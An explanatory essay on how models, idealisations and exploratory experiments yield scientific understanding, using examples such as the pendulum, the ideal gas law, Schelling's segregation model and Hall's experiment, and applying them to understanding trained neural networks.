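# Models and exploratory experiments as sources of scientific understanding, and their use in studying trained neural networks

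## Why might knowing the equations not be enough to understand something?

Philosophers of science distinguish scientific understanding, which means grasping how or why something happens well enough to reason about it in new cases, from describing it correctly or forecasting it. For much of the twentieth century, the leading account held that scientists understand an event by deducing it from general laws. Other philosophers give more weight to models, which are simplified stand-ins that scientists study to learn about a system, and to experiments, including those done before anyone has a theory of the effect in question.

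Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, are a new case for this old disagreement. Engineers know every equation such a program follows and can read every number in it, but nobody can explain in detail how a large one arrives at most of its answers.

### Explanation as derivation

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave the law-based view its standard form. They began with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops briefly and then rises fast. Heat reaches the glass tube first, so the glass expands, leaving more room inside, and the mercury sinks. Once the heat reaches the mercury, it expands much more than the glass, and the column climbs. Some statements in this account give conditions, such as the tube being made of glass and standing in hot water. Others give general laws about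 how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together they logically entail that the column will drop and then rise.

Philosophers call this the covering-law account because a law "covers" the event. Hempel and Oppenheim required that the description of the event follow deductively from the explanation, and that the deduction be impossible without at least one general law. They also required the explanation to be testable and its statements to be true.

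Laws can be explained in the same way. Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, given the mass and radius of the earth, so on this account Newton's theory explains Galileo's law. Each further "why?" leads to a more general law, and eventually to the most general theory, which is why the account made theory the source of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* quotes Hempel's 1965 statement that the deduction shows the event "was to be expected", and in this sense enables us to understand why it occurred. On this account, someone who knew the laws and the starting conditions, and could do the calculation, would have everything needed to understand the event.

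Hempel and Oppenheim also held that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. The same deduction explains an event if it has already happened and predicts it if it has not. They thought an explanation was fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction. By this standard, saying that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed is not a fully adequate explanation, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone.

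Later philosophers found deductions that meet the requirements but don't explain their conclusions. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this explains the shadow's length. One can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, but the shadow is not the reason the pole is that tall. Wesley Salmon gave the example of an argument that no man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, and therefore John Jones does not get pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills are not the reason he doesn't get pregnant. In both cases, the premises guarantee the conclusion but do not identify its cause.

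Michael Scriven attacked from the other side, with an explanation that seems to need no law at all: my knee hit the desk, and that is why the inkwell tipped over. Hempel replied that the word "caused", in such an explanation, tacitly claims that some law connects knocks and spills. Perhaps so, but the reply is no help with the flagpole, where all the laws are already in place. (Nancy Cartwright later questioned whether the fundamental laws of physics are even true of real objects.)

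The gap between predicting and understanding has since become a practical matter. Engineers now train networks to stand in for the differential equations of physics. Given the forces on an object, such a network can predict how the object deforms with a fraction of the usual computation, and its predictions are usually accurate when the inputs resemble those it was trained on. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, point out that people who build image classifiers celebrate accuracy, while a physical scientist also wants to know why. For example, a network might correctly predict every collapse of a column under compression without explaining why such columns can become unstable. Someone who knows the reason can think about a column of a shape nobody has tried, rather than having to hope that it is enough like the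 old ones for the network's predictions to hold.

### Data and phenomena

Even a good theory does not explain every number that an instrument produces. Bogen and Woodward (1988) illustrate this in *Saving the Phenomena* with the melting point of lead, about 327 degrees Celsius. Experimenters find that figure by taking many readings, which differ slightly even when the equipment works well. In one standard method, the experimenter puts powdered metal in a very thin tube, fixes a temperature sensor to the outside, and takes the reading when the tube changes colour. A small gap always separates the lead from the sensor, and the experimenter may notice the change a moment late. If the many small errors are independent, roughly equal in size and as likely to push a reading up as down, the average is a good estimate of the true melting point, though it need not match any single reading.

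Bogen and Woodward distinguish data from phenomena. Data are particular records from one experiment, such as thermometer readings of melting lead, and a phenomenon is the repeatable effect for which they are evidence, such as lead's melting point. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts near 327 degrees, but not why one reading was a tenth of a degree high, because that depends on the purity of the sample, the state of the thermometer, the attention of the observer and much else. Scientists therefore have to infer the phenomenon from the data before there is anything for a theory to explain, and Bogen and Woodward treat that step as a matter of statistics and error control. Ian Hacking, who used "phenomenon" in a similar way, thought that physicists create most of their phenomena in the laboratory, which Bogen and Woodward denied.

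### What a trained network is

A neural network is a large number of simple calculations joined together. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) starts with a single unit. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is max(0, z), which leaves a positive total z unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. If a unit has weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87, and the unit outputs 0.87. With a bias of −0.5, the total would be −0.13 and the unit would output 0.

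A unit's activation is the number it outputs. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. The layers between the input and the final answer are called hidden, though anyone with access to the program can read them. Activations change with every input, while the weights and biases (often both called "weights") stay fixed after training.

Nobody picks the weights of a real network by hand. Training starts from small random numbers and improves them step by step. The measure of improvement is the loss, a single number for how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. The usual method, gradient descent, works out for each weight how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

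new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

The learning rate is a number the engineer chooses to set the size of the step. If the slope for some weight is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight goes down by 0.2. The program does this for all the weights at once and repeats it many times.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Exclusive-or is the logical operation that gives "true" when exactly one of two inputs is true. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of an early kind, the perceptron, cannot compute it. Two layers can. Jurafsky and Martin give an example, adapted from an earlier textbook, in which the inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1:

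h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

(In their version the output also goes through max(0, z), which changes nothing here.) There are only four possible inputs:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | max(0, 0) = 0 | max(0, −1) = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
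| 1 | 1 | max(0, 2) = 2 | max(0, 1) = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

Nine numbers define this network completely. The four weights into the hidden layer are all 1, the hidden biases are 0 and −1, the output weights are 1 and −2, and the output bias is 0. Anyone who has these numbers and knows how to combine them can work out every answer. The fact that the network computes exclusive-or follows from the numbers, as the table proves, but a person could work out all four answers correctly without noticing it.

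The phrase also applies to networks with quite different weights. Let g1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and g2 = max(0, x2 − x1), and let the output be g1 + g2. This network gives the same four answers as the first. Somebody comparing the two lists of weights would see that they differ, but would need to do more work to find what they have in common.

There is also a useful description in between. In the first network, h1 counts how many inputs are on, and h2 is 1 only when both are. The output is the count, minus 2 when both inputs are on. Someone who knows this can answer questions about networks that are not in the table. Without h2, the network just counts, giving 0, 1, 1, 2. With −1 in place of −2, it computes ordinary "or", which is true when at least one input is on. The counting description is false for the second network, where each hidden unit responds to one input being on without the other.

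Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort such descriptions using a scheme from David Marr, who studied vision as information processing. Marr's computational level covers what a system computes and why (here, exclusive-or). The algorithmic level covers the procedure it uses (here, counting and correcting). The implementation level covers the multiplications and additions that carry out the procedure. For a neural network, we know essentially everything formal at the implementation level, and the open questions are at the other two.

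A short description such as "exclusive-or" leaves out cases that the equations cover. The first network outputs 1 when given 0.5 and 0.5, but exclusive-or isn't defined for those inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, which means replacing many observations with something shorter from which one could recover or predict them. They add that shortness alone is not enough; a zip file, for example, is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

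### When every equation is available

A table with four rows gives the exclusive-or network's output for every possible input. A network with a hundred inputs, each 0 or 1, would need 2^100 rows, which is more than 10^30, and real networks that take in photographs or pages of text would need even more. Nobody can write out a table that large, but deducing any one output is routine, since a computer does it whenever the network runs.

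Trained neural networks are an awkward case for Hempel's covering-law account. A network's output follows with certainty from its weights, its equations and the input, so in Hempel's sense the output was to be expected. People still ask why the network gave that answer, and they do not seem confused. The equations of one particular program are not laws of nature, as a defender of Hempel could object, but they play the role in the deduction that laws are supposed to play, and they hold without exceptions.

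Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what researchers know about a network in training: its architecture (how the units connect), its data, its loss, and the rule that updates the weights, including the random starting values and the learning rate. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden", they write. Researchers can also record every weight and activation during training, whereas in many other sciences people must infer the governing equations from observation. Simon and colleagues expect a mathematical theory of learning to succeed, but they say learning is hard to understand because a very large number of quantities affect one another in nonlinear ways and no one has yet found a simple description of the data.

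Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a researcher studying a trained neural network to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can move each atom at will. Natural scientists usually look for mathematics to fit what they observe, whereas people who study networks already have the mathematics and do experiments to understand it. Their measurements are exact, with no gap between the object and the sensor, but the distinction between data and phenomena still applies. The activations of one network on one input are data, however precise, and may not be evidence of anything repeatable.

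One response is to look for understanding in the training process instead of the finished network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines. The finished weights also describe the network completely, but nobody has a compact description in between. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, we understand networks best through the rules by which they develop and learn. This view has some merit, but it leaves out a good deal. Both exclusive-or networks above get every example right, so someone who knew only that training lowers the loss would have to look inside the network to tell which of the two a given training run had produced.

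Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and operations that cause it. A feature is a property that a network represents internally, such as the number of inputs that are on, which h1 represents. A circuit is a set of connected parts that computes something from features. The exclusive-or network is small enough to be a single circuit.

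The definition of a feature is less settled than that sentence suggests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several uses of the word, including for individual units, for directions in the space of activations (patterns spread over many units) and for the nodes of a circuit. Circuits are also not the only way to describe what happens inside a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes work from the 1990s on networks that read their input in sequence. Researchers grouped a network's hidden activations into a set of states, then modelled the network as a machine that steps from one state to the next. They chose to work with this simpler machine even though they could have had every weight.

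## How can a simplified or false model give understanding?

Physicists also use models that are simpler than the descriptions they could give, and they know that many of these models are false. An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood in a model, such as a frictionless surface. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, give several examples from physics, such as treating the earth as a single point when calculating its path round the sun, and assuming that the particles of a gas never affect one another. Some idealisations fail, as Einstein's model of an unchanging universe did. It is not obvious what anyone can learn from a model they know to be wrong, or how they can tell when to rely on it.

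### A pendulum, ideal and corrected

The ideal pendulum is a point of mass on a weightless string that never stretches, swinging in a vacuum from a frictionless pivot. Let L be the length of the string, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and θ the angle from the vertical, in radians. Gravity pulls the mass back along its arc with a force proportional to sin θ, so Newton's second law gives

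angular acceleration = −(g/L) × sin θ

The mass does not appear, because a heavier weight feels a stronger pull but also needs a stronger pull to accelerate it, in the same proportion. This equation has no simple solution, so textbooks add another falsehood and replace sin θ with θ. The two are close for small angles. At 20 degrees, for instance, θ is 0.349 and sin θ is 0.342. The pull is now proportional to the angle, and the pendulum swings there and back in a time

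T = 2π × √(L/g)

For a length of 1 metre, T is about 2.006 seconds.

This formula also applies to other pendulums and other conditions. The period does not depend on the weight, or on the width of the swing as long as it is small. Doubling the period requires four times the length. On the moon, where g is about 1.62 m/s², the same pendulum would have a period of about 4.94 seconds. A person who has followed the derivation can work out such results without timing anything, which a table of past timings would not allow.

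A real pendulum that swings out 20 degrees to each side takes a little longer than 2.006 seconds, because the true pull is weaker than the model's, especially near the ends of the swing. Suitably averaged over a whole swing, the pull is weaker by a fraction θ0²/8, where θ0 is the largest angle. The period varies inversely with the square root of the pull, so it grows by about half that fraction:

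T ≈ 2π × √(L/g) × (1 + θ0²/16)

With θ0 = 0.349 the bracket is 1.0076, and T is about 2.021 seconds. A clock geared for a period of 2.006 seconds would lose about 11 minutes a day at this amplitude, and about 41 seconds a day at 5 degrees.

Other corrections deal with other falsehoods. Suppose the weight is a brass ball with a radius of 3 centimetres, and L runs to its centre. These are the seconds that each correction adds to the ideal period:

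| Correction | Swing of 20 degrees | Swing of 2 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Width of swing, first term | 0.0153 | 0.0002 |
| Width of swing, next term | 0.0001 | 0.0000 |
| Size of the ball | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Buoyancy of the air | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The first term makes up nearly all of the total for the wide swing, but the size of the ball matters more for the narrow one. Which false assumption to correct first therefore depends on the pendulum and the accuracy needed, and many people who use pendulums never need to correct any.

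### Laws that hold in models

Nancy Cartwright argued in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) that the fundamental laws of physics are true of the objects in models, not of real situations. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two masses, and Coulomb's law gives the force between two electric charges. If two real bodies have both mass and charge, neither law gives the total force that moves them. Each law is therefore false as a description of what happens to them. Adding "if no other force is acting" makes the law true, but then it covers hardly anything. On Cartwright's account, physicists explain a real event by building a model that fits the laws exactly and resembles the event well enough. This is a problem for Hempel and Oppenheim, who required the statements in an explanation to be true.

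The law of gravitation by itself does not describe how the two bodies will move, even if it correctly describes one component of the force. The obvious reply to Cartwright is that each law does describe one component, and physicists then add the components up. She doubted that the components exist separately from the total.

As Luo and Chua explain, Ernan McMullin replied to Cartwright in 1985 that scientists can justify an idealisation by gradually putting back what it left out. His main example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which an electron circles a stationary nucleus. Bohr ignored relativity, although the electron moves fast enough for it to matter. Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity a few years later. His version predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, which consists of small splittings in lines that Bohr's model had treated as single. It also gave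 Bohr's results for an electron moving much more slowly than light, so Bohr's successes did not depend on ignoring relativity. Similarly, the corrected pendulum formula reduces to the ideal one as θ0 shrinks to 0.

Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan object that this asks too much, because scientists do not start from a full description of the world and then simplify it, so they have no full description to go back to. Luo and Chua accept the point, but argue that a less idealised model is enough for a check. Sommerfeld's atom still had a proton with no parts, and physicists didn't know what was inside protons until much later. Checking Bohr's model against Sommerfeld's still established a range within which Bohr's could be trusted.

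This seems the better view. The correction for a 20-degree swing shows how wrong the ideal pendulum formula is at that angle, and it can be calculated without a complete theory of string and air. But a successful correction doesn't guarantee that the rest of the model is right. Physicists gave up Bohr's orbits in the 1920s, even though Sommerfeld's corrections to them had worked well.

### Models between theory and data

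If laws apply to real things only through models, it matters where the models come from. Mary Morgan and Margaret Morrison, who edited *Models as Mediators* (1999), argued that scientists build them from both theory and data, along with mathematical shortcuts, analogies and guesses about what to leave out. Because a model is partly independent of both theory and data, people can use it like an instrument to learn about either.

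Morrison used the pendulum as an example because physicists have long used it to measure g. Rearranging the ideal formula gives g = 4π²L/T². Putting the 20-degree swing's time of 2.021 seconds into this formula gives 9.67, which is about 1.5 per cent too low. With the correction for the width of the swing, the same timing gives 9.81. The experimenter has to put the timing into a model to get g, because Newton's laws do not include its value at a particular place and a stopwatch measures only time. The experimenter also has to decide which corrections this pendulum needs.

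Morrison also discusses fluid flow. In the 1750s Jean d'Alembert calculated that a frictionless fluid would not resist a body moving steadily through it, but water does resist boats. By the 1840s physicists had equations that included friction, but they could not solve them for most shapes. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl reported watching water flow past obstacles in a small tank. He saw that friction mattered in a thin layer next to each obstacle's surface and hardly at all elsewhere, so he used simplified equations with friction for the layer and frictionless equations for the rest. The full equations already covered both regions, but it was the experiment that suggested where to divide them.

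Prandtl's case also shows why leaving out a small quantity can be risky. Water has little friction, but setting it to zero in a model removes the resistance completely, whereas ignoring the air around a pendulum does little harm.

Cartwright has since extended the argument beyond models. In the chapter *Theory + Experiment Do Not a Science Make*, she compares science to a giant Meccano set whose parts include theories, experiments, models, concepts, measures, statistical methods and much else. Each part relies on the others, so on this view it makes little sense to single out one as the source of understanding.

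### Theories that people can use

In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt proposed that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to scientists when its qualities, such as simplicity or being easy to visualise, help them use it to build explanatory models, which takes skill and judgement.

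De Regt also proposes that a theory is intelligible to a group of scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who sees that the pull on a pendulum at large angles is weaker than the simple model assumes can tell that wide swings take longer than narrow ones. They need the formula only to find out how much longer. A student who can put numbers into the formula but could not have guessed the direction of the effect would fail De Regt's test, at least on this point.

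The qualities that help one group of scientists understand a theory may not help another. In *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2005) argue that what counts as intelligible depends on context and changes over time. For instance, Christiaan Huygens could not accept that one body attracts another across empty space, but later physicists grew up with the idea and used it without difficulty.

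De Regt points out in *Scientific understanding* that scientists often gain understanding from theories and models that look highly unrealistic or even fictional. He concludes that a theory has to be intelligible to provide understanding but does not have to be true.

Kareem Khalifa reviewed the 2017 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews and liked much of it, but thought that these requirements were too weak. A just-so story made up to fit the facts can be easy to use, consistent and in agreement with every observation so far. Khalifa also found it unclear when an explanation counts as "based on" a theory, since de Regt does not require that it be deduced from the theory. The flagpole example is awkward for de Regt as well, because he accepts that in some contexts the length of a shadow explains the height of the pole. His account describes well what scientists can do once they understand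 something, but it is weaker on how to tell understanding from a convincing mistake.

### When the omitted details make no difference

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice offer a stricter standard for extremely simple models. In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), they argue that such a model explains because there is a separate account of why a whole class of systems behaves alike on a large scale, whatever their details. On their view, the features the model shares with the real system are not what make it explanatory.

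One example is a computer model of a fluid in which particles sit on a grid of triangles and move one step at a time to a neighbouring point. When particles meet, simple rules change their directions while keeping their number and total momentum the same. Nothing in water moves like this, but when the motion is averaged over many particles and steps, the flow through a pipe is fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls, and its speed follows the same curve in between as that of a real fluid flowing smoothly.

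A model might match a system closely by luck, so Batterman and Rice want to know why the details can be ignored. Physicists find out using a method called renormalisation, in which they repeatedly replace the small-scale description with averages over larger and larger blocks and track which differences between systems remain. Differences that disappear cannot affect the large-scale behaviour. If a grid of imaginary particles and a tank of water end up with the same description, we can learn about one by studying the other.

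The pendulum allows a much simpler argument of the same kind. When a small push displaces an object from a stable resting position, the force that brings it back is usually close to proportional to the displacement. This holds for almost any smooth force, except in special cases where the proportional part is exactly zero. A weight on a spring, a bottle bobbing upright in water and a pendulum therefore each keep nearly the same period when a small swing becomes slightly wider or narrower. The same proof covers all three, so they don't have to be checked separately.

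Shared features may still help explain why the grid behaves like the water. Both conserve momentum, and in both each particle affects only its neighbours. Without these features, the grid would not match the water. Batterman and Rice can answthat a list of shared features does not explain why those features are enough, whereas the averaging argument does. They have a point, but the averaging argument is itself supposed to be true, so even a minimal model that is false in nearly every detail needs a true account of why those details do not matter.

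### Whether understanding must rest on truths

Catherine Elgin goes further and concludes from such cases that some of the claims that contribute to scientific understanding need not be true or even believed. She calls idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". Angela Potochnik argues in *Abandoning Veritism* that idealisations help because they are false. (Veritism, in her sense, is the view that explanations must be true, or nearly so.) The world is complicated, and people who want an explanation are usually interested in one pattern in it. A false assumption removes the complications that would hide the pattern.

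Biologists who study cooperation use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They assume that a strategy spreads in proportion to its success, and ignore how animals or bacteria actually inherit traits. The resulting pattern applies to both bacteria and governments. Adding the correct genetics for one species would make the model more accurate about that species, but it would no longer show the wider pattern.

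Potochnik's best evidence is that scientists keep their idealisations even when they have something more accurate. Chemists still use the ideal gas law, and ecologists still use game theory where they could model the genes. This would be hard to justify if the only aim were to get closer to the truth. She also points out that biologists with different interests explain the same phenomenon in different ways, each with its own simplifications, and seldom try to merge their explanations. She still thinks the model as a whole should be roughly right about the pattern, even though the assumptions inside it are not.

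Michael Strevens agrees that idealisations are useful but gives a different reason. In a passage quoted in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, he calls the factors that an idealised model distorts "explanatory irrelevancies". On his view, falsely setting the forces between gas particles to zero is a vivid way of indicating that they make no difference to the behaviour being explained.

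The gas law is the main test case in this dispute, and the derivation is short. Suppose that N particles move in a volume V and never affect one another. The number of places where each particle could be is proportional to V, so the number of arrangements of all N is proportional to V multiplied by itself N times, or V^N. In statistical mechanics, the pressure P is kT times the rate at which the logarithm of this number grows with V, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. The logarithm of V^N is N × ln V, and it grows at the rate N/V. This gives P = NkT/V, or

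PV = NkT

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that the false part of this derivation is only a convenience. A more accurate equation, the virial expansion, does not assume that the particles ignore one another:

PV/(NkT) = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

In the virial equation, B describes the effect of pairs of particles on each other, C the effect of groups of three, and so on. When the gas is thin, the volume per mole, V, is large, and the terms B/V, C/V² and so on become tiny. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, B/V is about −0.005. The equation therefore lets us work out that the forces between particles hardly matter in a thin gas, and also when they begin to matter. The ideal gas model, which leaves these forces out, makes it easier to notice that they hardly matter, but it is right about this only because it agrees with the more accurate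 equation. If the extra terms had stayed large, the model's false assumption would have been misleading.

Sullivan and Khalifa add that making something noticeable does not in itself have any value for knowledge, since mistakes and prejudices can be noticeable too. They imagine people who realise that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only after assuming that gas particles are a community that has banished him. The assumption leads them to a truth, but few would count it as a contribution to physics.

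Khalifa had earlier co-written a defence of the opposite view. In *Non-Factive Understanding*, Doyle, Egan and colleagues set three conditions for a claim to count as a case of such understanding. The claim must be false, it must provide understanding of something, and neither dropping it nor replacing it with something more accurate may give better understanding. The last condition excludes falsehoods that are only steps towards a better account, such as Copernicus's circular orbits, which improved on what came before but which Kepler's ellipses improved on in turn.

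Doyle and his colleagues claim that the ideal gas passes this test. The assumption that its particles do not interact is not even nearly true, since far more than a few particles in a real gas interact. A gas whose particles never interacted could not settle down to a steady temperature. The short derivation of the gas law needs this assumption. The longer derivation explains better why the forces between particles are irrelevant, but the short one shows more plainly that they are, and it is easier to follow. The longer one also relies on an idealisation, because deriving the exact law requires letting the volume and the number of particles grow to infinity, although some philosophers deny that this counts as a falsehood.

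Their most striking example is liquid helium. It is not a gas of non-interacting particles, but modeling it as one predicts that its atoms will collect in a single quantum state below about 3.3 degrees above absolute zero. Real helium changes at 2.17 degrees into a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction. The predicted temperature is about 50% too high, but the model led physicists to the right kind of transition. Still, the example supports less than it seems to. The model explains why the atoms collect in one state, but not why the liquid flows without friction, which in current theory depends on forces between the atoms.

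The earlier defence assumed that making things easier to calculate and to notice is valuable for knowledge, but Khalifa later gave up this assumption. In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, he treats a good and correct explanation as the ideal and judges other kinds of understanding by how closely they match what it would provide.

His argument with Sullivan works well where scientists have the more accurate version, as they do for the pendulum. The term θ0²/16 shrinks as the swing narrows, so the corrected formula shows both that the width does not matter for small swings and why. But Spagnesi, in *Truth, Understanding, and Normativity in Scientific Models*, notes that in many cases the falsehoods are central to a model and scientists have no alternative to them. Collin Rice goes further in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*. He argues that a model's assumptions often interact so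 closely that nobody can separate an accurate part that explains from a false part that does no harm. The false assumptions make the mathematics possible, and the mathematics affects everything else in the model.

In *Author's Reply to Zoe Drayson*, Michael Kirchhoff defends the view that idealisations are neither true nor false of the real system, because they are tools and do not describe it. His example is the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics, which assumes an infinitely large population with random mating and no mutation, migration or natural selection. If a gene has two variants, A and a, which make up 60 and 40 per cent of the copies, the model predicts that 36 per cent of individuals have two copies of A, 48 per cent have one of each, and 16 per cent have two copies of a. If a biologist examines a large population and finds that only 30 per cent have one of each, something the model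 leaves out must be affecting the population, perhaps mating between relatives. The biologist can learn this from the mismatch without believing that the population is infinite.

The biologist still needs to know that the population is large enough to rule out chance as the cause of the mismatch. This is an ordinary factual question, and all of these accounts raise similar ones. Potochnik accepts that explanations need some standard of accuracy, and her opponents accept that a falsehood often helps people see a pattern sooner. They disagree about whether seeing the pattern more easily is part of understanding or only a way of reaching it. If understanding is the ability to reason about new cases, as de Regt's emphasis on skill suggests, it is hard to leave out ease of use entirely. But the reasoning must also get the new cases right, and whether it does depends on the facts.

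### How something could happen and how it does

A model may be clear and mathematically correct and still not describe what happened. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated cities is the usual example. He placed two kinds of people on a chequerboard and let them move whenever too few of their neighbours were of their own kind. When someone moves away, their neighbours of the same kind have one fewer similar person nearby, so some of them move too. The board ends up sharply divided, even when people would be happy in a mixed area and only want to avoid being heavily outnumbered.

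No real city matches Schelling's model. Emily Sullivan notes in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that in the model moving costs nothing, people can go to any empty square, there is no institutional racism, and everyone acts on a single preference. Many philosophers therefore say that Schelling gave a how-possibly explanation, which shows how segregation could come about but not why any actual city is segregated. To explain segregation in a particular city, researchers would need evidence from outside the model about whether residents had such preferences and moved because of them, and how much of the segregation came instead from laws, prices or landlords who turned people away. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*.

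James Nguyen, whose view Sullivan describes, thinks the model does represent real cities if people interpret it properly. On his reading, the inevitable segregation on the board means that a real city is susceptible to segregation if its residents have even a weak preference about their neighbours' race. This claim is more modest than saying that the preference caused Chicago's segregation, and it may well be true even if Chicago's segregation had other causes.

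A how-possibly explanation can be valuable without any such link. Schelling's chequerboard is enough to refute the claim that a sharply divided city must be full of people who insist on living apart. But it does not help decide between two possible causes that would produce the same map. For the pendulum, experimenters can settle that kind of question by changing one thing at a time. They can widen the swing, swap the brass ball for a wooden one or pump out the air, and check whether the period changes by the amount that each correction predicts.

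## Can experiments establish a phenomenon without a theory of it?

An experimenter who pumps the air away from a pendulum to check a correction already has a theory of pendulums. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking thought that his colleagues had concentrated too much on experiments of this kind, in which the theory comes first. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983) he wrote that "experimentation has a life of its own". He makes his case over several chapters, and it runs roughly as follows:

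1. Experimenters often find an effect before anyone has a theory that predicts or explains it.
2. Many of these effects occur in a pure form only inside apparatus that people have built.
3. Making such an effect occur reliably takes skill and work, and is a different achievement from explaining it.
4. People can go on producing a reliable effect after they have given up the theory that first accompanied it.
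5. Experimenters can therefore establish a phenomenon without a correct theory of it, and sometimes without any theory of it.

Hacking thought that the order of theory and experiment varies between sciences and over time. He later described a clear case of theory coming first, in *Another New World Is Being Constructed Right Now* (2006). In 1925 Albert Einstein, building on work by Satyendra Nath Bose, predicted that the atoms of a very cold gas would collect in a single quantum state. Experimenters first made such a gas, a Bose–Einstein condensate, in 1995.

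### Herschel's coloured glasses

In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel was observing the sun through a telescope, using coloured glass to protect his eyes. He noticed that some glasses let through little light but left him feeling heat, while others let through plenty of light and hardly any heat. He had not set out to study heat, but he now spread sunlight into a spectrum with a prism and put a thermometer in one colour at a time. The reading rose by nearly 7 degrees Fahrenheit in the red, a little over 3 in the green and 2 in the violet. It also rose when he moved the thermometer past the red end of the spectrum, where he could see no light, and he judged the heating to be strongest just beyond the red.

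Herschel changed his mind about what he had found. At first he suggested that the invisible rays were like light, except that the eye could not respond to them. After many more experiments on how glass and other materials transmit heat and light, he decided that the two were different. Later physicists returned to something like his first view, and now class both the invisible rays and visible light as electromagnetic waves. Anyone who put a thermometer beyond the red end of the spectrum during those decades could have got Herschel's result, whichever view they held.

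Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that no evidence is independent of theory in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* illustrates their view with a mercury thermometer, since even a simple reading depends on a theoretical concept of temperature. Herschel relied on that concept, and on the belief that mercury expands evenly as it warms. But he did not need to assume that the sun gives off invisible rays, and the mercury might not have risen. The objection would be more serious if reading the thermometer required accepting a theory of radiant heat. Hacking also held that observing is a skill, and that people can notice something before they have a theory of it. Herschel's feeling of warmth at the eyepiece is a fairly good example.

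### Hall's gold leaf

Edwin Hall's experiment of 1879 began with a theory. As a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University, Hall read James Clerk Maxwell's treatise on electricity and magnetism. Physicists knew that a magnet pushes sideways on a wire carrying a current. Maxwell wrote that this force acts on the wire, not on the current inside it. If the wire could not move, he thought, the current would soon flow exactly as it would without the magnet.

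Maxwell had written that a magnet acts on the wire carrying a current, not on the current itself. In *On a New Action of the Magnet on Electric Currents*, Hall (1879) explained why he found this unnatural. A magnet generally does nothing to a wire without a current. When there is a current, the force depends on the current's strength, and the size and material of the wire hardly matter. Hall then read an article by the Swedish physicist Erik Edlund that assumed the opposite of Maxwell's claim, and asked Rowland about the disagreement. Rowland also doubted Maxwell and had already made a hasty, unsuccessful attempt to detect an action on the current itself.

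Hall first reasoned that a magnet that drew the current to one side of a wire would leave it less room, so the wire's resistance should increase. He put a flat spiral of wire, half a millimetre thick, between the poles of an electromagnet. His instruments could detect a change in resistance of one part in a million. From 7 to 11 October he took 520 readings, with the magnet on, off and reversed. The average change was a decrease of one part in five million, which was far too small to count and in the wrong direction. (Earlier that year he had seen what looked like an increase. Leadstone (1979) reports in *The Discovery of the Hall Effect* that Hall traced it to the poles of the magnet squeezing the wire.)

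Hall did not conclude that Maxwell was right. Some physicists suspected that electricity was an incompressible fluid, and a magnet might press such a fluid against one side of a wire without moving it there. The resistance would then stay the same, but a voltage would appear between the two sides. Rowland had already looked for such a voltage in a metal plate, and he now advised Hall to repeat the experiment with gold leaf mounted on glass. On 28 October the needle of Hall's galvanometer, which detects small currents, moved decisively.

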